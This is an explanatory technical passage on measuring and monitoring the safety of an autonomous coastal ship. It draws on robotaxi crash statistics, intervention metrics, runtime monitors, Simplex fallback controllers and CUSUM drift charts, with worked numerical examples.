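Robotaxis in American cities have driven far enough for researchers to compare their accident rates directly with those of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* summarises a 2026 study by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Human drivers in the same four cities over the same period, 2021 to 2024, covered about 222 billion miles and, according to Collision Repair Mag, had 900,509 police-reported crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Allowing for chance in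 a count of 64 crashes, Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate.

Results for single cities are less reliable when they are based on fewer miles. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At the human rate for all four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result by nearly half.

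If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they took about 3.3 million hours to drive 50 million miles, which equals about 380 years of continuous operation by one ship. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, but says that it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. The analysis is Waymo's own, although the underlying crash reports are public.

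Waymo's explanation of its method also describes an error that shipowners could easily make, which is to compare a count of vehicles with a count of crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the correct benchmark is 3.3. Similarly, a collision between two ships is one accident but involves two ships, and an owner who used the accident rate as the benchmark would make an autonomous ship look up to twice as dangerous as it is. Location matters just as much. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, which is a good reason to compare a coastal ship with conventional ships on the same route.

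Reporting rules can distort a comparison even more. American companies that operate automated cars must report incidents so minor that most drivers wouldn't call the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 828 reported incidents from 2021 to 2024 and found that only 12 to 36 per cent, depending on the definition, were serious enough to compare with police records. Companies also filled in the forms differently. Waymo entered "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returned 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company.

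A tow is an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because fleets tow any automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is light. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up a share of severe crashes ten times as large for automated cars as for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained. Unmanned ships could present the same problem, since they may need a tug for a fault that a crew would have repaired on board.

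### Time spent degraded or in fallback

A single ship accumulates hours in a degraded state much faster than it accumulates accidents. If the coastal ship sails 1,000 hours in a season and spends 40 of them in a degraded state, the share is 4 per cent, and a change to 8 per cent the next season is worth investigating. The owner should record the number of episodes and their causes as well as the total hours. Eighty half-hour episodes suggest passing rain or a loose connector, while one 40-hour episode suggests a broken radar and a long wait for a spare part. Entries into a fallback state are easy to time because IMO expects the ship to notify its operators when they occur.

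The total hours a ship spends degraded can also fall without any improvement in the system. If the owner lowers the camera's visibility limit from 2,000 to 1,500 metres, the ship will record fewer degraded hours even though the camera works no better. Seasons are therefore comparable only if the limits stay the same or the owner recalculates earlier seasons with the new limits. The total also omits failures that the monitor misses, so the owner needs to know the monitor's error rate before treating a low total as good news.

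### Interventions and the people who make them

A disengagement occurs when a car's automated driving mode stops and a person takes over. California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year, so disengagements per mile became a popular way to rank the companies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares a best result of 76 disengagements per million miles in 2019 with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for American cars. It describes a required disengagement rate as promising at first sight, but lists factors the data omit, including the type of road and changes in the technology under test.

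A change in route can lower a ship's overall intervention rate even when the ship needs more help in each kind of water. Suppose the coastal ship spends 500 hours of its first season in sheltered transit, with 2 interventions per 100 hours, and 500 hours approaching ports, with 20 per 100 hours. That makes 110 interventions in 1,000 hours. The next season it spends 900 hours in transit and 100 near ports, and the rates rise to 3 and 25 per 100 hours. The total still drops to 52, because the ship spends much less time near ports, where it needs the most help.

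*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) makes a similar complaint, that the Californian reports often did not show where and when disengagements happened. It proposes maps of interventions and adjusts its measures for how dependable the safety driver is. For a ship, such a map might show that a third of interventions happen at one ferry crossing, which a small change of route could avoid.

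It also matters who started the intervention. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) distinguishes automated disengagements, started by the vehicle, from manual ones, started by the test driver, and planned ones, in which engineers inject a fault. Research reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that automated disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers did not trust the technology. The drivers may also have been right to step in. A car starts a disengagement only if its software detects a problem, so an update that made the software worse at detecting its own mistakes would reduce the automated count and leave more for the driver to catch.

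The driver's influence on the disengagement rate is the hardest to remove. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), disengagements per mile should not be used as a safety indicator, because the result depends on the driver's skill in supervising, which changes as the automation improves. Using this measure would also give companies an incentive to improve the number instead of safety. Drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less and react more slowly, even if the car has not changed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports average reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds at disengagements and predicts that they will lengthen as trust grows.

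An invented example for the coastal ship shows how two opposite developments can produce the same rate. All figures are per 1,000 hours.

| | Situations that needed help | Supervisor acted | Supervisor missed | Unneeded interventions | Recorded interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First season | 20 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Second season, better automation | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Second season, less attentive supervisor | 20 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 15 |

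In both versions of the second season, the recorded rate falls by half. Missed situations fall from two to one with better automation, but rise from two to eight with a less attentive supervisor. The ship's log contains the figures in the last column, but the owner needs to know those in the third.

Evaluators can replay each intervention in simulation to see what would have happened without it, which separates the interventions that prevented a collision from those that were merely cautious. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles of driving and reported the simulated contacts alongside the real ones. It used "disengagement" for any event in which the automated mode was switched off, which is broader than the definition in some Californian rules, so disengagement figures from different sources may not be comparable. Replay works less well when the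 outcome depends on what the other vessel would have done, and it cannot reveal a situation in which nobody intervened.

To find missed situations, someone has to review encounters that the supervisor let pass. Random checks are inefficient because, at eight missed situations per 1,000 hours, 100 hours of randomly chosen recordings would contain fewer than one on average. The reviewer will find more by starting with every encounter in which a vessel came within a mile and nobody acted.

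### A set of measures that check one another

Each of these measures has a weakness that another can reveal, so the coastal ship's owner would do best to report them together, with separate figures for each kind of water and the hours sailed there.

| Measure | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, groundings and other contacts | Actual harm | Almost everything on a single ship, because events are so rare |
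| Smallest passing distance in each encounter, with a count of near misses | How close the ship comes to harm in ordinary traffic | Boats that the ship never detected |
| Root mean square cross-track error | How accurately the ship keeps to its route | Traffic, and mistakes in the planned route |
| Number, length and cause of degraded and fallback episodes | Loss of equipment and reserves | Failures that the monitor does not detect |
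| Interventions, split by who started them | How often the automation gets help | Situations in which it needed help and got none |
| DCPA and TCPA when the supervisor acted | Whether help comes early or late | Situations that the supervisor did not notice |
| Replays, and reviews of close encounters without an intervention | Whether interventions were needed, and what the supervisor missed | Events outside the recordings |

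Suppose the rate of interventions halves. If the limits, the passing distances and the time left when the supervisor acts have not changed, the automation has probably improved. If instead the supervisor acts three minutes later than last season and reviewers find more close encounters in which nobody acted, the owner should look into the supervisor's workload before assigning them a second ship.

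## Detecting a departure while it happens

An owner can wait until the end of a season to find out that a ship has begun to pass other vessels more closely. But a radar failure leaves only minutes to respond, so software on board has to detect it from the data available at that moment. Runtime monitors do this in five main ways. All five compute a score from the data and compare it with a threshold, but they measure different things and fail in different ways.

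| Monitor | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | One reading, such as wind speed | Compares it with a fixed limit | Inside or outside | Accepts a wrong reading that is in range |
| Rule over time | A series of readings or predictions | Finds the smallest margin to the limit | A margin, negative if the ship breaks the rule | Depends on predictions that turn out wrong |
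| Sensor comparison | Several readings of the same quantity | Compares the difference with normal error | Agreement or disagreement | Misses sensors that fail together |
| Model uncertainty | The answers of a learned model | Measures confidence, or the spread between answers | A confidence score | Passes a confident mistake |
| Out-of-distribution detection | The input to a learned model | Measures its distance from the training data | Familiar or unfamiliar | Rejects harmless novelty and passes familiar inputs that the model gets wrong |

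### Range checks

A range check needs almost no computing power, and an engineer can test it completely. It can also have several thresholds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), a study of automated valet parking, divides rain into light, moderate and heavy, with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog into five classes, the worst with visibility below 60 metres. A ship could slow down in one class and call its supervisor in the next.

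A range check can miss a wrong reading if the number is plausible. A wind sensor stuck at 12 knots will pass every check against a 30-knot limit, even in a gale. The monitor should also check how old each reading is and whether the readings vary as real wind does.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports how 34 developers monitored autonomous components in operation. Monitoring of values and ranges was the most common answer, at 29 per cent of answers. Monitoring of requirements made up 21 per cent, and checking that a command had its intended effect made up 16 per cent. This last check is useful on a ship. If the software orders ten degrees of rudder and the heading has not begun to change half a minute later, something is wrong even though every reading is in range.

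The developers also said what happened when a component broke its rules. The most common answer was notifying a human operator, at 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for handing control to the operator. These are probably shares of all answers given, because respondents could choose several answers, yet all the percentages add up to roughly 100. The survey is weak evidence of how developers monitor learned perception now, because it dates from April to June 2019 and only 12 per cent of the components in it used machine learning.

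### Rules that cover a stretch of time

One reading is not enough to check a rule such as "Stay at least half a nautical mile from other ships for the next 20 minutes". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such rules so that a computer can check them. It has terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window.

STL also gives each rule a robustness score, which *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes as the margin towards violation. The score is positive if the ship keeps the rule. For an "always" rule it is the smallest margin at any moment in the window. If *d*(*t*) is the distance to another ship in nautical miles, the score for the half-mile rule is

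*ρ* = min<sub>t</sub> (*d*(*t*) − 0.5)

In the encounter with the tanker, the predicted distance is 4.2 miles now, 1.8 miles after ten minutes, 0.6 miles at the closest approach and 1.0 mile after 20 minutes. The margins are 3.7, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.5 miles. The score is the smallest margin, 0.1, because an average would hide how little room is left at the closest approach.

For an "eventually" rule, such as "slow to 6 knots at some point in the next five minutes", the score is the largest margin in the window, because one success is enough. If the ship has to keep two rules at once, the combined score is the lower of the two. But a margin of 0.1 miles can't be compared directly with a margin of 2 knots. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, address this in their maritime monitor by dividing distances by a maximum speed, which turns the margin into a time. For example,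 with a maximum speed of 12 knots, a margin of 0.1 miles becomes 30 seconds.

A monitor that uses only past measurements may also have to report before the window has ended. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) extends the score to such incomplete records. Suppose five of the 20 minutes have passed and the smallest distance so far was 0.7 miles. The final score can no longer exceed 0.2, but it could still fall to zero or below.

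Predictions fill in the rest of the window and add errors. Dietrich and colleagues therefore calculate the set of positions and speeds that the other vessel could reach, and then the lowest and highest robustness within that set. If the tanker's speed could be anywhere from 9 to 10 knots, its closest approach is between 0.6 and 0.38 miles, and the robustness is between 0.1 and −0.12. An ordinary STL monitor that assumed 9 knots would show the rule as kept. The owner of the interval monitor has to choose whether it alerts when the lower figure turns negative, which will often be unnecessary, or when the upper figure does, which may be late.

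Dietrich and colleagues tested their monitor in simulation and with small physical vessels in waves. They report that it detected risk better than ordinary STL and a commonly used risk measure, especially in waves. To limit the real data they needed, they took the largest and smallest disturbances in their experiments and treated everything in between as equally likely. The calculation therefore leaves out any wave larger than those they recorded. Their rules also deal with two vessels at a time, so the tests give little evidence of how the monitor would perform in a crowded harbour approach.

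### Sensors that check one another

Two instruments that measure the same thing should agree to within their normal errors. If two anemometers each have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 knot, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 knots. A threshold of three times that, 4.2 knots, would seldom cause a false alert, but it would miss the sensor from the earlier example that reads 10 per cent low, because that sensor is only 3.3 knots out in 33 knots of wind.

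When two instruments disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. A third instrument can settle it by majority, unless two share a fault. Until someone finds the fault, the cautious course is to use whichever reading is closer to the limit.

Identical copies are a poor choice for such a comparison because they can all contain the same fault. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern among common-cause failures. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to learned components and prefers different algorithms or sensor types.

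Different sensors can still fail together, as the coastal ship's camera and radar may in heavy rain. If both miss a small boat, their readings will match even though the water isn't empty. A monitor that treats matching readings as evidence of safety therefore needs a separate measurement of the rain.

### When a learned model is unsure

Software that detects boats usually attaches a confidence score to each detection. The simplest monitor rejects any detection that scores below a threshold, but neural networks often give high confidence to wrong answers.

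Developers can get a better estimate by training several networks separately and comparing their answers. If five networks give an object a probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 of being a boat, there is little doubt. If they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the spread shows that the networks have learned different things about such objects. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reports that both methods are too approximate for most safety-critical use during operation, though they can help with testing beforehand.

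Caution is needed because networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, and because the software assigns confidence scores only to objects it detects. If it overlooks a kayak, there is no low score to trigger the monitor, although this is the error a supervisor most needs to know about.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add information about the surroundings. They build a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to effects through probabilities, from the uncertainty of the detector, the quality of its training data, and conditions such as rain, fog and light. During operation, the network uses measured conditions to estimate how likely the detector is to be right, with a variance. The same detection would be given less confidence in thick fog than on a clear day. However, someone has to supply the probabilities that link fog to errors, and there will be little evidence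 for them on a new ship.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection asks whether an input resembles the data from which a model learned. Suppose that the training images of a ship's camera had an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 20, and an average contrast of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A new image has a brightness of 60 and a contrast of 30. It is three standard deviations from the average on the first measure and two on the second. If the two vary independently, its distance from the average is

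√(3² + 2²) = 3.6

The monitor flags the image at a threshold of 3.5, which neither measure would have reached alone. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool in this field, extends the calculation to measures that vary together.

Other detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on familiar images reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. Hodge and colleagues describe ODDIT, a maritime system in which a simulated copy of the vessel predicts the vessel's next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. This could give a supervisor some advance warning if the prediction is right.

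An unfamiliar input may be harmless. In their review, Hodge and colleagues retell an example from McAllister and colleagues, in which a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network may become very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to collisions. On a ship, a newly painted foredeck at the bottom of every image could have the same effect. An ideal detector would react only to features that matter for the task, and Hodge and colleagues list building one as an unsolved problem.

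A familiar input may also be dangerous. A model trained on thousands of images of grey boats on grey water may still miss some of these boats because it learned the examples badly. Hodge and colleagues also point out that things with very different meanings can share textures and shapes. An upturned hull, for example, might closely resemble one of the many rocks in the model's training images.

The review distinguishes two kinds of change that call for different responses. In a covariate shift, the same kinds of object look different, as when a model trained on daytime data has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the objects or their meanings are new, as with a road sign the model has never seen. A supervisor could deal with the change from day to night by relying on radar until morning, but somebody has to identify a new object.

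Hodge and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate these detectors. Some equate "out of distribution" with "unsafe" and accuracy with safety, although a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time may fail in exactly the hazardous cases. Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data remain hard to detect. Few papers report computation time, and fewer still report the worst case, which matters if an alert has to arrive within seconds. Hodge and colleagues recommend that designers specify in advance how many false positives they will accept for a given detection rate.

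### How three monitors performed on a landing aircraft

Three measures describe how often a monitor is right. Here, a case is bad if the monitor should flag it and good otherwise.

True-positive rate = bad cases flagged ÷ all bad cases

False-positive rate = good cases flagged ÷ all good cases

Precision = bad cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

A test on separate images can supply all three, but it cannot measure detection delay, which requires a departure that unfolds over time.

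*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports such a test, on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained a small object detector on synthetic images of 22 runways. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 original training images lay inside the ODD they had defined, so they removed the rest. They then tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, counting an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or placed it too inaccurately. By this strict standard, about 20 per cent of the images were errors.

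The researchers added three monitors in series. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range for a normal approach. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured the brightness, saturation, disorder and number of edges in each image, and rejected any image with an extreme value. The third, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, rejected a result if the network's internal values differed from those that had accompanied correct detections in training.

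The researchers give their results as shares of all images. Converted into the three measures above, they are as follows.

| Monitor | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The three monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught almost half. They also rejected 39 per cent of the correct results. One image in five was an error, so a monitor that rejected images at random would have had a precision of 20 per cent, and the first two did hardly better. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject any image from outside the approved approach, even if the detector would have handled it. Still, a camera with all three monitors would be unavailable for much of a normal landing.

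The researchers then degraded the same images with fog, two kinds of blur, excessive brightness and electronic noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor was much better at catching errors on these images, but often because it rejected almost all of them. In the thickest fog, the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images, and the monitor rejected 94 per cent of those. Under the strongest noise, the monitor rejected every image and therefore caught every error.

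With frosted blur of medium strength, 39 per cent of the images led to errors, and the OOD monitor caught fewer than one in six of them. The monitor inside the network did worst under the strongest noise, which disturbed the network most. There, 82 per cent of the images led to errors, and it caught about 6 per cent of them. The researchers therefore suggest using the OOD monitor first to remove obviously abnormal images, then leaving the finer decisions to the monitor inside the network. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

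### Why most alerts about rare events are false

In the landing test, one image in five was bad. A ship is in trouble for a far smaller share of its time, so precision is much lower, even with a better monitor.

Suppose that a monitor on the coastal ship makes one check a minute, and that the ship is in a true departure in 1 of every 10,000 minutes. The monitor has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week, it will on average flag 0.95 of a true departure and 100 normal minutes. Its precision is

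0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the supervisor gets about 14 false alerts a day from this one ship and a real one about once a week.

Detecting every departure would raise the monitor's precision only to 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could produce only about one false positive in every 10,500 checks, or one a week. On a ship with eight such monitors, that weekly limit would apply to all eight combined.

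A rate per check can also mislead. If a monitor checks once a minute, it has ten chances to detect a ten-minute departure. If each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the departure, the monitor will almost certainly detect it by the second or third check. But if the monitor cannot recognise that type of failure, it will miss the departure on all ten checks. An owner should therefore ask what share of departures the monitor reports and how quickly, as well as what share of minutes it classifies correctly.

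### Waiting for a second and third opinion

One remedy is to raise an alert only after three positive checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given checks are all false positives is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 1,440 checks a day, a false alert would then occur about once every two years instead of 14 times a day.

Requiring three detections in a row delays the alert. The third check comes two minutes after the first, and at 12 knots the ship covers 740 metres in that time. The chance that all three checks detect a real departure is 0.95³, or 86 per cent, and if any check misses it, the count starts again. On average the rule adds 2.3 minutes, or about 840 metres. A departure that ends in less than two minutes produces no alert.

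In the earlier example of the radar failure near the barge, the supervisor had 30 seconds to spare, so an extra two minutes of detection delay would make the turn 90 seconds too late. The rule is more reasonable for wind that takes half an hour to build, provided the designer includes the extra minutes in the response time when setting the warning value.

The gain is also much smaller than calculated, because errors are seldom independent in bad weather. Spray on the camera that causes a false positive at 14:00 will probably still be there at 14:01. Suppose the overall false-positive rate is still 1 per cent, but each false positive has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 14 false positives a day then arrive in about three runs, averaging five checks each. Since 64 per cent of runs last at least three checks, the rule leaves nearly two false alerts a day, over a thousand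 times as many as if errors were independent.

Checking every ten seconds would shorten the wait to 20 seconds, or about 120 metres, but two images taken ten seconds apart are even more alike than two taken a minute apart, so the second adds less evidence. Confirmation from a source with different weaknesses is usually better. If the camera monitor reports poor visibility, an independent visibility meter can confirm it at once. The owner can estimate the benefit only from the ship's own records, by counting how often both sources were wrong at the same time.

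A sudden and severe failure leaves no time to wait for more evidence. When the radar stops sending data, the monitor should report it at the first missed update, even though the cause will sometimes be only a loose connector.

### A simple controller that can take over

If the supervisor may not respond in time, an automatic controller has to act first. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal conditions and may be complex, learned and impossible to verify. A high-assurance controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller if the other is about to do something unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

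The advantage of this pattern, known more generally as run-time assurance, is that engineers have to prove only the simple controller and the decision module correct. *GURU* traces its use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes run-time enforcement as a practical complement to design and testing, particularly while complete verification of realistic learned systems is infeasible.

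The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the coastal ship's simple controller can only stop the ship, slowing it by 0.03 metres per second each second. From 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, the ship needs about 635 metres to stop. The module checks the distance every ten seconds, in which the ship covers 62 metres, and the radar may be wrong by 50 metres. The simple controller must therefore take over when an obstacle ahead is still about 750 metres away.

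If engineers can guarantee only two-thirds of that braking force, the stopping distance is about 950 metres and the switch has to come at about 1,060 metres. The ship will then stop for many obstacles that the complex controller would have avoided. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this as the main limit of Simplex, because the complex controller can operate only within the region certified for the simple one. Working with mobile robots, they prepare several simple controllers and calculate the safe region during operation from current conditions. A ship could similarly switch farther from an obstacle in a following wind and closer to it in calm water.

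Bansal and colleagues, who include Sha, describe the same problem in road vehicles. An earlier system, Perception Simplex, uses a conventional laser-based detector that is certain to find any obstacle above a certain height, and the required height increases with distance:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

Here *y* is the height of the obstacle, *x* is its distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the learned software misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car completely. This can slow the car considerably even when the learned software has no fault.

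In their new design, when the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the limit that the action would break and requests another proposal. The safety layer takes over only if the second proposal also fails. For instance, if a ship's planner proposed passing a tanker at 0.4 miles, the safety layer would send back the half-mile limit and could accept a new course that passes at 0.6 miles. The simple controller must still have time to act after the second proposal, so the exchange uses up some of the margin.

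Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects a safe action if three assumptions hold. The safety check must never approve an unsafe action. From every state in a defined region, the simple controller must have an action that keeps the system in that region. The safety software must also operate within its stated conditions.

A car stopped on a quiet road nearly meets the second assumption, but a ship with its engine stopped does not, because it drifts. The ship's simple controller therefore has to hold position or steer to open water, which requires working thrusters. The third assumption needs its own monitor because the proof no longer applies if, for example, the safety layer finds obstacles by radar and rain keeps the radar from detecting them.

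Switching back to the complex controller can also cause problems. If it regained control as soon as an obstacle was more than 1,060 metres away, control could switch back and forth every few seconds when the distance reading fluctuated by 50 metres. A designer can prevent this by returning control only beyond 1,500 metres, or only after the supervisor agrees. Jäger and colleagues mention a related problem, chattering, in safety filters, which correct the complex controller's commands instead of replacing it. Some research systems leave the choice of fallback to a vision-language model, but any such elaboration complicates the part that engineers have to verify.

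## Detecting slow drift in performance

Range checks and backup controllers do nothing about a slow loss of performance, like the one caused by salt on the coastal ship's camera, which can go on for months before the ship comes near a limit. To detect the loss sooner, someone has to record how well the ship performs at a known time, then add up small differences from that record until the total is too large to be due to chance.

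### Four causes of drift

Worn steering gear makes a ship wander from its track, and slime or weed on the hull makes the ship burn more fuel at the same speed. *Comparative study of global pooling for pre-departure ship fuel consumption prediction* (Im, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even light slime raises a frigate's total resistance at 15 knots by about 11 per cent.

The surroundings can change while the ship stays the same. If a new ferry line crosses the route, or a fish farm narrows the fairway, the ship will pass other vessels more closely than it used to. Some changes happen every year, such as the arrival of small boats in summer.

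A software update can suddenly change how a ship behaves. For example, a new version of the collision-avoidance software might start turning the ship nine minutes before the closest approach instead of eleven. One such change may be harmless, but the combined effect of several can be harmful.

People may also start to use the system differently. Supervisors who have come to trust automatic docking may switch it on in stronger winds than before. Average docking performance then falls because the conditions are harder, even though the automation itself has not got worse.

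The owner needs to know the cause, because cleaning the hull won't help if an update caused the problem. The timing often gives a first clue. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A jump on the night of an update suggests the update caused it, while a slow rise that ends when a diver cleans the hull suggests fouling.

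### A baseline and a running total

A baseline records the average and usual spread of normal performance, along with the conditions at the time. Suppose hourly readings of the coastal ship's cross-track error, its distance from the planned track on either side, average 10 metres when the ship is new, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The steering gear then wears, and the average rises to 14 metres. A single reading of 14 metres cannot show this change, because the ship often produced such readings when it was new.

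The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest reading and *m* is the baseline average of 10 metres. The allowance *k*, here 2 metres, keeps ordinary variation from adding up. Readings above 12 metres therefore raise the total *S*, and those below lower it, but never below zero. The chart gives an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*, here 20 metres.

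These invented readings come from the first nine hours after the rise:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (m) | 15 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| *S* (m) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 22 |

The alarm comes in the ninth hour, although no single reading is unusual. On average, *S* grows by 2 metres an hour (14 − 10 − 2), so it should take about ten hours to reach 20 metres.

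The chart also helps to date the change. *S* was last at zero in hour 2, so the owner should look for something that happened around then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula *m* + *k* + *S* ÷ *N* for the new average, where *N* is the number of readings since *S* was last zero. Here it gives 10 + 2 + 22 ÷ 7, or about 15 metres, not far from the true 14.

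### Checking the chart against published tables

A plain three-sigma limit gives an alarm when one reading is three standard deviations from the average, which for this ship means above 22 metres. Published tables allow a fair comparison with a CUSUM chart. The software company SAS lists average waiting times for CUSUM charts by *k* and *h*, which here are 0.5 and 5 standard deviations. The textbook chapter gives the same figures for a two-sided CUSUM, which also watches for a fall, and includes figures for a two-sided three-sigma limit. The figures for a one-sided three-sigma limit follow directly from the normal distribution.

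| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 10 to 14 m |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, rises only | 931 hours (39 days) | 10.4 hours |
| Three-sigma limit, rises only | 741 hours (31 days) | 44 hours |
| CUSUM, both directions | 465 hours (19 days) | 10.4 hours |
| Three-sigma limit, both directions | 370 hours (15 days) | 43.9 hours |

The ten-hour estimate is sound, and the CUSUM detects the change about four times as fast with fewer false alarms. Its advantage disappears for large changes. If the average jumped by three standard deviations, to 22 metres, the plain limit would need 2 readings to detect it and the CUSUM 2.6. According to the textbook chapter, engineers often run both charts together.

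The usual choice for *k* is half the rise that the owner wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states that this choice detects a rise of that size faster than any other chart with the same interval between false alarms. The threshold *h* sets the balance between detection speed and false alarms. Raising *h* from 20 to 24 metres delays detection by only two hours, to 12.4 hours, but lengthens the interval between false alarms from 39 days to 106.

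These figures describe an average that jumps once and stays there. If wear instead raises the error by half a metre a day, the average takes four days to reach 12 metres, and *S* tends to grow only after that. An owner looking for still slower changes would do better to chart daily or weekly averages, which vary less.

### Bad weather and a bad system

The tables also assume that readings are independent. Hourly cross-track errors are correlated because wind, current and cargo change slowly, and a camera monitor's repeated false positives in spray are correlated too. Im and colleagues found that records from the same passage between ports were strongly correlated, so in their main comparison they kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test data. Half of those passages lasted about 13 days or more.

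Correlation causes false alarms because *S* adds up readings that share a cause. If a strong crosswind raises the average error to 14 metres for half a day, *S* will probably pass 20 metres even if the steering gear has no fault.

The effect can be large. If 80 per cent of any deviation from the average carries over to the next hour, the total deviation over 24 hours has a standard deviation of 53 metres, compared with 20 metres for independent readings. The allowance takes 48 metres off that total, so any day with a total deviation above 68 metres will set off the chart. That happens on about one day in 4,000 with independent readings but one day in ten with these correlated readings, and shorter spells of bad weather add more false alarms. The published table gives one false alarm in 39 days from all causes together.

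False alarms can be far more frequent in the field than the tables predict. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, recorded ships in the Bosphorus broadcasting their identity and position. Each radio transmitter distorts its signal slightly differently, and the researchers used a CUSUM to check whether a signal came from the ship it named. At one threshold, theory for independent readings predicted at least 21,000 transmissions between false alarms. Ten days or more after recording the ships' normal signals, the researchers measured about 108. They attribute the gap mainly to a shift in the signals over those days, so correlation between readings is at most part of the cause.

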